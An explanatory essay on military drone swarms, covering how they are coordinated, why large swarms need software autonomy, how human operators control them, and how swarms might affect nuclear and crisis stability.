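# Military drone swarms: the autonomy they need and their effect on strategic stability

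## What swarms, autonomy and strategic stability are

A military drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that exchange information and adjust to one another to carry out a common task. The vehicles may be aerial (UAVs), underwater (UUVs) or ground-based (UGVs), and they need not carry weapons. Armed forces hope that many cheap vehicles working together could search wide areas, or get past defences that can stop only a few aircraft at a time. By 2021 at least eleven states had announced research programmes on military swarms (Hälterlein, 2025, *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*).

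A common argument is that swarms need more autonomy than single drones, and that this extra autonomy affects strategic stability. In this argument, software must make some decisions because nobody can steer every member of a large group by hand. Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms.

Either step could be wrong even if the other is right. A swarm may need more software than a lone drone only to avoid collisions and divide the work, while people still pick every target. Or swarms may do a great deal without human help and still leave nuclear rivals as secure as before. Large drone attacks may also unsettle those rivals for reasons that have little to do with autonomy, since drones have become cheap and even a thousand uncoordinated ones can use up a defender's missiles.

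### Ten drones and one valley

Suppose a commander wants to find a vehicle in a valley and divides the valley into ten lanes. A pilot with one drone flies the lanes in turn. Using ten drones and ten pilots cuts the search to roughly a tenth of the time, and the drones need no more autonomy than before because the pilots coordinate by talking. If drone four hits a power line, its pilot tells the others and one of them takes over lane four.

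An uncoordinated salvo is a group of many drones or missiles sent at once that do not adjust to one another. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, suggests the name "proto-swarms" for attacks of this kind. Ten pilotless drones searching a valley would be uncoordinated in this way if each flew a fixed route up its own lane. If one crashed, its lane would go unsearched because the other nine could not detect the loss.

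In a swarm, the ten drones would broadcast their positions and the ground they have covered. If drone four's signal stopped, software aboard drones three and five would split its lane between them, without anyone on the ground having to act or notice.

Verbruggen treats this internal communication and coordination as the defining feature of a swarm. So does *Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Its working definition requires only that robots coordinate their actions towards a shared goal. Neither definition sets a minimum size, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report expert opinions that put the smallest possible swarm anywhere from two vehicles to forty. They also exclude some very large groups. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded each one, so the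 show was closer to the salvo in the valley than to the swarm.

This makes swarms hard to identify. From the ground, a salvo and a swarm may look the same until some drones are lost and the survivors either close the gap, as a swarm would, or fail to. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli acknowledge that an observer who does not know the algorithms will struggle to tell them apart. A press report of a "swarm attack" is therefore evidence that many drones arrived together, but on its own it is little evidence of whether they coordinated.

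### Where coordination happens

Software can do the coordinating in several places. Verbruggen describes four command structures, two centralised and two decentralised.

Under centralised control, one leader commands every member of the swarm. In the valley, a lead drone collects the reports, detects that drone four has stopped reporting and redraws the lanes for the rest. Verbruggen writes that centralised swarms find good-enough solutions quickly and that people can plan their behaviour in advance. However, these swarms need a lot of computing power, distribute orders slowly and depend on the leader. Designers can reduce that dependence with a line of succession. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a rule that passes command to the surviving drone with the lowest tail number, or to the one flying highest. Succession works only if the new leader has the necessary equipment, so designers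 must pay to equip more than one drone to lead.

A hierarchy has intermediate layers of command. One drone might lead a squad of five in the upper valley and another a squad of five below it, each reassigning its own squad's uncovered lanes. A single failure then does less harm, and a squad leader can respond to nearby events without waiting for orders. However, orders from the top must pass down through the layers, which takes longer as the group grows. Experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consulted thought the arrangement suited small groups best.

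Many swarm robotics researchers would not call either of these a swarm. Verbruggen includes them because discussions of policy and strategy usually do. Excluding them would also leave out some of the systems most likely to enter service, since a commander who wants a predictable weapon may well choose one with a central leader.

In coordination by consensus, there is no leader. The drones divide the work among themselves, for instance by voting or by auction. When lane four falls vacant, each drone's software calculates how much time and battery it would need to take the lane over, and the drones compare the figures. If drone three could get there in two minutes and drone five in four, drone three gets the lane. Losing any one drone would not stop the search, and adding an eleventh is easy. But each drone bids using only local information, so the group can settle on a division that someone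 with a view of the whole valley would reject. A human supervisor also has trouble judging how far the negotiation has got. Verbruggen notes that people cannot readily perceive the local exchanges that produce a consensus.

Emergent coordination does not even need the auction, because each drone responds to its neighbours and surroundings. If all ten drones follow the same three rules, which are to keep 200 metres from the nearest drone, fly up the valley and turn back at the ridge, they may well spread into an even line and sweep the ground from side to side, although none has been told to form one. Behaviour is emergent when it arises from interactions between members and nobody programmed it into any one of them. Emergent coordination needs little or no radio traffic, which is an advantage against an enemy who jams signals, and it lets simple machines produce complicated results.

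A swarm's behaviour is also hard to predict. Engineers can check that each drone obeys its three rules, but Verbruggen explains that this does not tell them what the group will do. In practice, they make small changes to the algorithms and rerun the experiment until the group behaves as they want. She cites researchers who doubt that an operator could always abort the mission if a swarm began to act dangerously, though she adds that verification is not impossible in principle and that people are working on it. Hälterlein goes further and argues that a swarm modelled on nature inherits the riskiness of natural swarms along with their adaptability. He bases this on US military and technical documents, which show how the people who build and buy swarms think about the danger, but not how often real swarms misbehave.

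Unpredictability is less of a problem for swarms that do not rely on emergent coordination than talk of "unpredictable swarms" implies. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an alternative in which every drone carries a library of pre-programmed behaviours and a person chooses among them. Such a swarm's actions are easier to foresee, at least until the drones meet a situation that the library does not cover. Designers can also mix methods, for example by having the drones share data through consensus while one drone leads the others.

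The same study compares its own set of control methods on resilience, predictability, human influence, speed and technical sophistication, and finds that none is best on all five. The more a design depends on one controller, the easier it is to predict and disable. These rankings are judgements based on the literature, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 experts, made when no military swarm was yet in service. They are a reasonable guide to which qualities trade off against each other, but a poor guide to the size of those trade-offs.

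### What passes to software

A machine can do one job unaided and need help with the next, so "more autonomy" is too vague a phrase to test. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) recommends stating which functions are autonomous, and to what degree, before arguing about whether a whole weapon is. It also warns against reading too much into the word "autonomous", because a machine executes processes and does not make decisions it can be held responsible for, as a person does. When writers on drones say that software "decides", they mean only that no person intervenes at that point.

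For the drones in the valley, five functions matter.

| Function | In the valley | Does a lone drone face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Following a route without hitting the hillside | Yes |
| Spacing | Keeping clear of the other nine drones | No |
| Task division | Taking over lane four after the crash | No |
| Target recognition | Picking out the vehicle from rocks and farm trucks | Yes |
| Engagement | Attacking the vehicle | Yes, if it carries a weapon |

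In coordination autonomy, software decides movement, spacing and the division of tasks within the group. Only spacing and task division are unique to groups, but navigation also changes in a swarm because the right route for one drone depends on where the others are. The US Air Force encountered this difference when it began to test Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from military aircraft. Planners were used to having a flight plan for every aircraft. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the Perdix drones worked out their paths in the air, so the planners had to learn to think in terms of a box of airspace that the drones would stay within.

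Engagement autonomy means that software selects a target and attacks it without a further human decision. A swarm does not need it. Suppose a drone films the missing vehicle, and an officer studies the pictures and orders an attack on it. The swarm's software then chooses only which drone will attack, picking the closest one with a suitable warhead. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use a similar case to illustrate decentralised control.

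That division of labour is not entirely clean, because the choice of drone determines the size of the warhead and the direction of approach, and either may affect whether nearby civilians are harmed. Still, software that assigns drones to an authorised attack differs from software that finds its own targets.

The distinction is easiest to miss when the order is general. If the officer says "attack any armoured vehicle in the valley", a person has described a class of targets and the software picks the individual targets. United Nations drafting treats this as autonomous engagement. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator has set the target's parameters. The text comes from the expert group on such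 weapons that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition agreed that year, which Lundgren and Wood quote, keeps the core of the earlier description and adds that the engagement results in loss of life.

Engagement autonomy can also exist without a swarm. Lundgren and Wood point out that anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, meet the broad definition of autonomous weapons that most governments and campaigners use. So do missile-interception systems and even landmines, and all of these have been around for decades. They therefore list "swarmed" and level of autonomy as separate properties of a weapon. Showing that a swarm needs coordination autonomy therefore does not show that it needs engagement autonomy, which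 is what most of the alarm about "killer robots" concerns.

Target recognition falls between the two. Software that labels a shape on a screen "probable missile launcher" does not itself attack, and a person may still give the final order. But Verbruggen observes that an operator with the formal power to order a strike can still fail to question the software's recommendation. This is partly why she includes unarmed swarms in her analysis, since the information they gather can lead to a deadly attack with another weapon.

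People usually describe the human role by its position relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the software must wait for approval before it acts. A person on the loop watches and can intervene, but the software goes ahead if nobody does. A person is out of the loop when the software acts without giving anyone a chance to intervene. These positions apply to particular functions, so one swarm can involve all three at once. In the valley, nobody could usefully approve each small change of spacing, so people are out of that loop. A supervisor might watch the reassignment of lanes and occasionally overrule it, while any attack waits for an officer's order.

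Most designs for large swarms assume supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits and intervenes only in exceptional cases. This may be more worrying in an attack than in a search. Verbruggen notes that a supervisor who has to take over in an emergency needs time to work out what is going on, and makes rushed decisions without it. Under the US Defense Department's definition, which Lundgren and Wood reproduce, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further input is autonomous even if an operator can override it. Whether the ability to override amounts to meaningful human control, the contested standard that people must keep real influence over each use of force, is a legal and political question.

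### Stability and the fear of a first strike

The terms used to discuss strategic stability come from the Cold War fear that one side might destroy the other's nuclear weapons before the other could fire them. A state that can absorb such an attack and still retaliate has a second-strike force. Submarines with ballistic missiles are the standard example, because an attacker cannot destroy submarines it cannot find. If both sides have such a force, neither can avoid retaliation by striking first.

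The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment defined strategic stability in two ways in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), and people still use both definitions. Altmann and Sauer (2017) quote them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Crisis stability is the degree to which the characteristics of nuclear forces reduce the incentive to use them first in a crisis. A weapon is destabilising if it adds significantly to that incentive, above all if it encourages a government to attack quickly, before it has reliable information and time to weigh its options. Arms-race stability concerns the time between crises. A deployment is destabilising in this sense if the rival is likely to respond to it and the response is likely to induce "a still higher level of deployment on the first side".

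Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, show how a technical change can undermine crisis stability. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys only 50 silos and has no missiles left, while its enemy still has 50. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with the 200 warheads on 20 missiles and keep the other 80. These numbers are invented and oversimplified, but they illustrate the logic that worried planners. Each side now does much better by striking first than by striking second, even though neither has become more aggressive.

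Each side can also see that the other has made this calculation. Altmann and Sauer describe the result as pressure to launch on warning, which means firing after a warning of attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive 10 to 30 minutes later. Under such pressure, a faulty radar reading could start a war. Scares caused by human and technical errors in early-warning systems helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences and to prioritise cutting missiles with several warheads.

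Missile defence can drive an arms race, because if one side builds interceptors, the other can restore its threat by building more missiles than they can stop. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in a study that each side would have a strong incentive to add offensive weapons unless it was convinced that it could not afford to counter the other's defences, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*. Arms race instability and crisis instability can also reinforce each other. Altmann and Sauer write, for example, that the arms race produced multiple-warhead missiles, which made crises more dangerous, and that fear of a first strike led to the building of nuclear submarines.

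Altmann and Sauer also stretch the concept of crisis stability. The 1985 definition covers only the incentive to use nuclear weapons, but they include escalation from peace to conventional war and from one level of violence to a higher one. The wider usage has precedent in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, whose preamble aimed to eliminate the capability for surprise attack. But it makes the claim that swarms damage crisis stability much easier to support. A swarm that tempted one army to attack another's tanks early in a border dispute would damage crisis stability in the wide sense, but would do so in the narrow sense only if the fighting affected nuclear forces or the warning and command systems they depend on.

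The vehicle in the valley could instead be a truck carrying a nuclear missile. Such trucks survive by moving and hiding, and like submarines they can form part of a second-strike force. If ten drones could find them reliably, the trucks' owner would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, and the drones' owner would have a reason to strike before the trucks moved again. That is crisis instability by the 1985 definition, and drones carrying only cameras could cause it, without any engagement autonomy. Coordination adds to the instability only to the extent that a swarm finds trucks better than a salvo does. If no drones were lost, ten drones on fixed routes would find a parked truck about as well as a swarm would. The swarm does better when defenders shoot some drones down or the truck drives off, because the remaining drones then have to change course.

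## Calculations and theory: why a swarm needs more autonomy than a single drone

Ten pilots in radio contact could make those course changes themselves. They would be slower than software, but the search would continue. The case for handing this work to software therefore rests on the choice to field far more drones than pilots. Operators then cannot pay attention to every drone or keep track of how the drones relate to one another, some events happen too fast for a person to respond, and the communication links carry too little data or fail. Rough calculations can estimate these limits. They make a strong case that software must coordinate the drones, but a much weaker case that it must choose the targets.

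### How many drones one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can handle at once. A widely used formula for it comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to put it right again. While one robot works unattended, the person can deal with others, so:

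fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 50 seconds and each intervention takes 10 seconds, an operator has time to help five other drones before the first needs help again. One operator can therefore manage six drones, helping one at any moment while the other five fly unattended.

One operator can handle 100 drones at 10 seconds each only if every drone can operate without help for 990 seconds, or sixteen and a half minutes. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers nearly 20 kilometres in that time. If each drone needed help every 50 seconds instead, the operator would have to cut each intervention to about half a second.

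These are best cases, because neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that drives on a compass bearing until it meets a tree or a rock, and it needs help more often where the obstacles are dense. Drones are also obstacles to each other, so adding more to a valley shortens each one's neglect time unless something keeps them apart. Interaction time rises with the size of the group, because the operator has to find the drone that needs help and work out what is happening around it. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this catching up limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

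Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, extend the interaction time in the formula to include the time a drone spends waiting for help, since waiting has the same effect as a longer intervention. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem. In the original formula, the operator is busy all the time, but they cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The table applies each correction separately to the example above, using an illustrative ten-second wait.

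| Assumption | Drones per operator, if each can fly 50 seconds unattended | Time each drone must fly unattended, if one operator has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 6 | 990 seconds |
| Operator busy at most 70% of the time | 4 | About 1,420 seconds |
| Each drone waits 10 seconds for attention | 3 | 1,980 seconds |

When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times in predictions for a simulated mission, the predicted fan-out (the number of aircraft one operator can control) fell by up to 67%. It fell by 36% even with highly automated aircraft that needed the operator only for exceptions, because operators still took time to notice problems.

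The term "neglect time" may also cover two different quantities. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can. If a drone can manage alone for 50 seconds but its operator checks on it every 20, the other 30 seconds bring little benefit. The robot's ability sets only an upper limit, and in the study the two most common models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. Better software therefore raises fan-out only as far as operators learn to rely on it.

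The older formulas assume that the vehicles work independently, so they apply to an uncoordinated salvo as much as to a swarm. With one operator for 100 drones, each drone would have to operate unattended for the same 990 seconds even if none ever had to adjust to another. The limit on the operator's attention therefore shows that drones in large numbers need more autonomy, but not that they need to coordinate.

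### Pairs of drones, and commands that cover them all

Drones must coordinate when the right action for one depends on what another is doing. Each of *n* drones can get in the way of *n* − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Going from 10 drones to 100 increases the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, a factor of 110.

Hiring more operators does not solve this. If ten operators control ten drones each, every operator has 45 pairs to watch, which accounts for 450 of the 4,950. In each of the other 4,500 pairs, the two drones have different operators, so the ten operators would have to talk to one another constantly to keep the drones apart.

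The count overstates the problem in one respect, because drones at opposite ends of the valley can ignore each other. If each drone has to keep track of only its six nearest neighbours, 100 drones give about 300 pairs that matter. But the drones keep moving, so those pairs keep changing, and a person or a computer has to keep working out which they are.

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) classifies tasks by how the operator's effort rises with the number of robots, in the notation computer scientists use to compare algorithms.

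If the robots work independently and each needs the same attention, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, written O(*n*). Examples are robots that search separate areas and a person who has to authorise each weapon release. Fan-out is a special case of this class, in which doubling the number of operators doubles the number of robots they can control.

The operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots, O(>*n*), when the operator has to manage how the robots depend on one another. For example, when several robots push one box, correcting one of them requires correcting the others.

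In the third class, O(1), the operator's effort stays constant as the swarm grows. An officer who draws a boundary on a map and orders the swarm to search inside it does the same work for ten drones as for a thousand. However, according to Kolling and colleagues, the robots must handle interactions such as avoiding collisions by themselves. Without software for spacing, the officer would also have to keep 4,950 pairs of drones apart in a swarm of 100.

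The most direct argument for coordination autonomy is that the operator's workload, which would otherwise grow faster than the swarm, need not grow at all. In practice, the workload rarely stays constant throughout a mission, because dividing a swarm and sending its parts to different places takes separate commands. Perkins (2025) also finds, in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, that group commands are necessary at large scale but leave the operator less able to observe and direct individual members.

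### A quarter of a second

If two drones are ten metres apart and each flies towards the other at 20 metres a second, they close at 40 metres a second and collide in a quarter of a second. A person takes about that long to press a button when a light comes on. A remote pilot also has to spot the danger on a delayed video feed, choose a manoeuvre and send it. If this takes two seconds in total, it must start while the drones are at least 80 metres apart.

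Wide spacing can therefore substitute for fast software. Planners can also give every drone its own altitude or lane. These measures make the swarm less dense and less flexible. A square of ten by ten drones is 720 metres across when the drones are 80 metres apart, compared with 90 metres when they are 10 metres apart. Drones that must stay in their own lanes cannot converge on a target from several sides or fill a gap that another has left.

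A lone drone flying at 40 metres a second also has only a quarter of a second to react when it is ten metres from a cliff. But the cliff is stationary, while two drones trying to avoid each other can swerve into the same space and collide. They therefore need either a shared convention, such as each turning to its own right, or time to exchange their planned paths. The convention is a very simple form of coordination autonomy, which a drone flying alone does not need.

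### Links in the air, on the ground and under water

Kolling and colleagues conclude that swarms tend to have less bandwidth and longer delays than other robot systems. How much bandwidth a swarm has depends on what lies between the vehicles.

Drones in the air often have a clear path to one another, and a radio signal crosses three kilometres in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A link that carries ten million bits a second delivers a 100-kilobyte photograph in less than a tenth of a second. Congestion is a bigger concern than delay because all the drones share the available frequencies. The swarm can reduce congestion by calculating its centre and spread and sending those to the operator instead of every drone's position.

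On the ground, hills, walls and trees weaken or block radio signals. A UGV may have a good link at one street corner and none at the next, and an aerial relay can help only while it survives. But a UGV that loses its link can at least stop, unlike an aeroplane.

Sea water absorbs ordinary radio signals, so UUVs usually communicate by sound. Sound travels through the sea at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message to an operator three kilometres away takes two seconds and the answer another two. The link may carry only a few thousand bits a second, and at 2,000 bits a second the same photograph would take almost seven minutes to send. Communication between close neighbours is easier, since sound covers 30 metres in a fiftieth of a second and slow vehicles have longer to react. Reaching a human operator is harder. Kolling and colleagues give the example of underwater gliders that surface for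 a brief satellite connection and then rejoin the swarm. Cummings and Mitchell warn that waiting for an operator can be extremely hazardous for vehicles that must surface to communicate.

Jamming masks a signal with noise, so its effect depends on how strong the signal is at the receiver. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is ten kilometres from its operator and 100 metres from the nearest other drone, and both transmit with equal power in all directions, the other drone's signal arrives 10,000 times stronger. A jammer can therefore cut off the operator while the drones still receive one another's signals. The operator can narrow the difference in signal strength with a stronger transmitter or a directional antenna.

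On the ground, a hill that weakens the operator's signal to a UGV may also shield the vehicle from a jammer. But even a little noise can drown out a weak signal, and an airborne jammer can transmit over the hill. Under water, loud noise can mask acoustic messages, and a vehicle that surfaces to use a satellite is also exposed to radio jamming.

Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, describe an imaginary battle that depends on this difference. Five hundred drones share a common picture of the fight over short-range links while the enemy jams their contact with headquarters. Bates runs a start-up that licenses software for this kind of distributed system, so she has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The physics supports the scenario as long as the jammer stays at a distance. If the jammer flies in among the drones, it can break the short links too,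 and the swarm may split into groups that cannot reach each other.

Jamming has less effect on drones that coordinate without transmitting. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare one such method to a school of fish, in which each fish watches its neighbours, and another to a sports team, whose players know what the others will do because they are all running the same play. But drones that watch their neighbours with cameras may lose sight of them in smoke or darkness, and a plan shared in advance can go out of date.

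A lone drone that loses contact with its operator can fly straight home. If 100 drones lose contact at once and all fly straight home, they converge on one landing site at about the same time, so a swarm needs to coordinate even to abandon its mission.

### Dividing the work without a controller

One method is to give every drone the same facts and the same rule for acting on them. Suppose the valley is nine kilometres wide, ten drones each search a 900-metre strip, and drone four crashes. Its neighbours detect that its regular signal has stopped and relay this until all nine remaining drones have the same list of which drones are left. Each drone then divides nine kilometres by nine and takes the strip that matches its place on the list, without an order from any other drone. The third drone from the west, for example, searches the ground between kilometres two and three.

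The method fails if the lists differ. If drone three has no record of the crash, it stays in its old strip, between 1.8 and 2.7 kilometres, and 300 metres go unsearched. This is why Bates and Quick argue that artificial intelligence alone will not produce a swarm. Even highly capable drones may all chase the same truck if they cannot agree on what is happening.

Drones can also reach consensus on a number by repeatedly averaging their own figures with their neighbours'. Suppose three drones in a row estimate that a truck is 0, 3 and 9 kilometres along the valley road, and the two outer drones can receive estimates only from the middle one. If each drone replaces its estimate with the average of its own and those it receives, the estimates become 1.5, 4 and 6, then roughly 2.8, 3.8 and 5, and finally settle near 3.9, whereas the plain average of the original figures is 4. This rule gives the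 middle drone extra influence because it has more neighbours, whether or not it has a better view of the truck. Designers can correct for that if they notice it.

Drones can hold an auction without an auctioneer, giving each task to the drone that can do it using the fewest resources. If every drone hears every bid, each can work out the winner for itself. If some are out of range, the drones can relay the lowest bid they have heard until it reaches everyone.

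A sensible-looking auction can still divide the work badly. Suppose the valley has its original ten lanes, lanes four and ten need cover, and only drones one and six have battery to spare. Moving from one lane to the next takes one minute. In the auction for lane four, drone six bids two minutes and drone one bids three, so drone six wins. Drone one must then cover lane ten, which takes nine minutes to reach. If drone one had gone to lane four and drone six to lane ten, both lanes would have had cover within four minutes. The drones could avoid this mistake by bidding on combinations of lanes, but this would take more messages and more computing.

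If jamming splits the swarm in two, each half may hold its own auction and send a drone to do the same job. This wastes battery in a search, and in an attack it could put twice the intended number of warheads on a target.

### Why testing each drone does not test the swarm

In a hypothetical swarm of ten drones, each is programmed to follow 50 metres behind any drone it sees in front, or to fly a search route if it sees none. Engineers could test each drone on its own a thousand times without finding a fault. But if the first drone rounds a hill and comes up behind the last one in the line, it will follow that drone, and the whole group will circle the hill until the batteries run out, even though every drone is obeying its program.

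Models of animal groups behave in much the same way. Kolling and colleagues describe a model in which each member moves away from others that are very close, lines up with those at a middle distance and heads towards those further off. The same rules can produce a loose swarm, a rotating ring or two kinds of parallel movement, depending on the size of the three zones and where the members start, so you cannot predict how the group will move by testing one member.

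Testing the whole group is better, but the group has too many combinations of states to test. If each drone can be searching, turning or returning, ten drones have 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, combinations. A hundred drones have about 5 followed by 47 zeros. Specialists call this the state space explosion, and Verbruggen cites it as one reason engineers struggle to find and reproduce errors in emergent swarms.

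A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has time to test. Kolling and colleagues describe one showing that a group of robots will gather at a single point, provided that each can learn its neighbours' positions and that there are no obstacles. In a real valley, the hillsides are obstacles, and jamming may prevent the robots from learning their neighbours' positions. Verbruggen adds that models of whole swarms often fail in practice because signals arrive out of sync, designers build some randomness into each member, and no member has complete information. In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how individual rules relate to group behaviour in swarms in general. Engineers can still prove useful things about a particular design under stated conditions.

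Human supervision is only a partial remedy. In the fan-out formula, more attention helps a robot, but a swarm that is still rearranging itself can do worse if the operator interferes, an effect known as neglect benevolence. In Verbruggen's example, a partly scattered swarm receives several orders to regroup and scatters further. An operator who sees what looks like a failure may therefore have to decide whether to leave the swarm alone.

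Arithmetic shows that a hundred drones flying ten metres apart on changing courses need software to coordinate them, but it cannot show that any particular program will work reliably.

### What is left for people to decide

Nearly all the calculations so far concern how vehicles move and share work. The number of targeting decisions depends instead on how many targets there are. If a hundred drones find three missile trucks, an officer has three decisions to make, while there are 4,950 pairs of drones to keep apart.

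An armed swarm can wait for those decisions. As in the earlier example of the filmed vehicle, an officer can order each attack while the software chooses only which drone carries it out. The officer does not have to watch 100 video feeds or prevent collisions, and the link has to work only long enough to carry one picture and one reply. This swarm satisfies all four constraints, and a person still chooses the targets.

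*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, a 2018 paper by Hussein and Abbass, allows for such designs. It lists four levels of swarm autonomy, from manual operation to full autonomy, and at one intermediate level the swarm often relies on human instructions for its decisions. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the aircraft followed planned routes and carried out scheduled checks of the damage by themselves, but an operator had to arm and fire the weapons. Those aircraft did not coordinate, so the simulation shows only that a machine can fly itself without also deciding when to shoot.

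A swarm that waits for human permission to attack can still hit a fixed target, such as a bridge, if its communication link fails, because a person can designate the target before launch. If the swarm has to find its targets, its owner must choose whether drones that lose the link will wait, return home or let their software pick targets. Only the last option is engagement autonomy. It appeals to militaries because an enemy who knows that the drones wait for permission can protect his trucks by jamming the link. But the owner of a single drone sent to hunt for trucks faces the same choice, so the pressure for engagement autonomy comes from jamming, not from the size of the group.

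Fleeting targets create a similar problem. The time to send the picture, study it and reply must be shorter than the time the target remains exposed. A truck parked for an hour leaves plenty of time, but one that will reach a tunnel in 40 seconds may not. Under water, where a photograph takes seven minutes to send, a human cannot decide on most moving targets unless the vehicles can send something much smaller. A swarm can sometimes ease this time pressure, because several drones can keep a moving truck in view from different sides while an officer thinks, whereas a lone drone might lose it behind the first ridge.

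Swarm size matters most when approvals come too slowly. If each of 100 drones finds its own target, the officer's work grows in proportion to the number of drones, which is why Kolling and colleagues put the authorisation of weapon releases in the O(*n*) class. An armed force can assign more officers to approve strikes, as long as the links can carry the extra traffic. Adding officers does not solve the problem of collisions, however, because most pairs of drones that could collide have different operators. Slow approvals are therefore partly a staffing problem, and the number of officers needed depends on how much scrutiny the law requires for each strike.

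One remaining objection is that the officer sees only what the software forwards. If the drones detect 40 vehicles and send pictures of three, the software has done part of the selecting, even though a person approves every attack. The designers could have the software forward all 40, but that would use up the attention and bandwidth that the filter was meant to save.

This also makes engagement autonomy a short step. Hussein and Abbass distinguish automation, what a swarm can do, from autonomy, its freedom to do it. A swarm that can pick three likely missile trucks out of 40 vehicles and decide which drone should attack each one already has most of the capability it needs to attack without approval. Its owner could remove the wait for approval by changing only the software.

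## Laboratory and field trials of people controlling swarms

An officer who directs a hundred drones with one order controls them only if the drones do what the order meant and the officer can tell when they don't. Researchers have studied this kind of control with simulated swarms since the early 2010s, and armed forces have tried it outdoors with real vehicles. One trained person can direct several dozen vehicles while the software and network are working. But people find it hard to judge a swarm's state, and a failed link can leave them unable to correct it.

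### Four ways to steer

In their survey, Kolling and colleagues sort the ways of controlling a swarm into four types. The first is to switch the drones from one behaviour to another, as when an officer searching the valley switches them from searching to gathering. The second is to keep the behaviour but change a setting, for instance by widening the gap between drones from 200 metres to 300. The third is to act through the surroundings, by marking a point on a shared map that attracts or repels nearby drones. The fourth is to steer one drone by hand and let the others follow it.

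*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) has a slightly different list, which includes commanding a chosen subgroup. It notes that most research assumes people can program a swarm's members or send them commands. The paper is about steering groups that allow neither, such as schools of fish. The assumption can also fail for drones if jamming blocks their commands.

*Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis, 2012) compared two ways for operators to direct 50 to 200 simulated robots in foraging tasks, in which robots look for scattered objects. Some operators selected groups of robots and gave each group a behaviour, while others placed beacons that influenced any robot nearby. A swarm with no operator did best in open areas, but operators who selected groups did best in cluttered ones, perhaps because they could see a way round obstacles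 that each robot sensed only from close by.

### Judging a swarm by its looks

An operator needs to know what the swarm is doing to steer it well, but the link may carry little of that information. Nunnally, Walker and colleagues (2012) tested three levels of bandwidth in *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues*, again with a simulated foraging task. Operators did badly at the lowest level but well at the highest and at the middle level, where the display summarised the swarm's overall properties.

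That helps swarms with weak communication links, but a summary can hide important differences. If it gives only the swarm's centre and spread, ten drones in a ring look the same as ten drones split into two groups on opposite sides of the ring. An operator might be content with the first arrangement but need to act immediately on the second.

People may also trust a swarm for the wrong reasons. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms with Varied Levels of Autonomy* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people searched for targets with a swarm under manual, autonomous or shared control. The participants could not easily perceive how well the swarm was performing, so they based their trust on its physical characteristics. An operator who does this could leave a swarm to search the wrong area because its formation looks tidy, or interrupt one that looks disordered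 but is about to find its target.

Even keeping track of which drones are in a swarm takes effort. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed people seven-second clips of drones flocking across a screen. The drones came in four colours, and one drone vanished partway through each clip. Participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. Guessing would give the right colour a quarter of the time. Sixteen people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between clips, and another 18 watched swarms of 8 to 24 that changed by up to 16.

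When the swarm shrank slightly, people tended to report a higher workload than when it had been that size all along. When it grew slightly, they tended to report the same workload or a lower one. Both effects disappeared when the swarm changed by eight drones at a time. Accuracy changed instead, falling after increases and improving after decreases. One participant described a large increase as more stressful and worse for performance.

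If this carries over to a battle, an operator whose swarm is losing a drone or two at a time gets less relief than might be expected from having fewer drones, and one who suddenly receives more drones may miss things. But Hunt and colleagues call the results for small changes modest, and their 34 online volunteers only watched. They also acknowledge that software could report a missing drone automatically, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

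### When it is better to wait

Suppose ten drones have been flying round a hill and the officer orders them to regroup. Five have formed a cluster in the open. The other five are 280 to 400 metres behind it, following at 10 metres a second. Each drone's radio reaches 300 metres, and to save bandwidth each drone passes on new orders only every five seconds.

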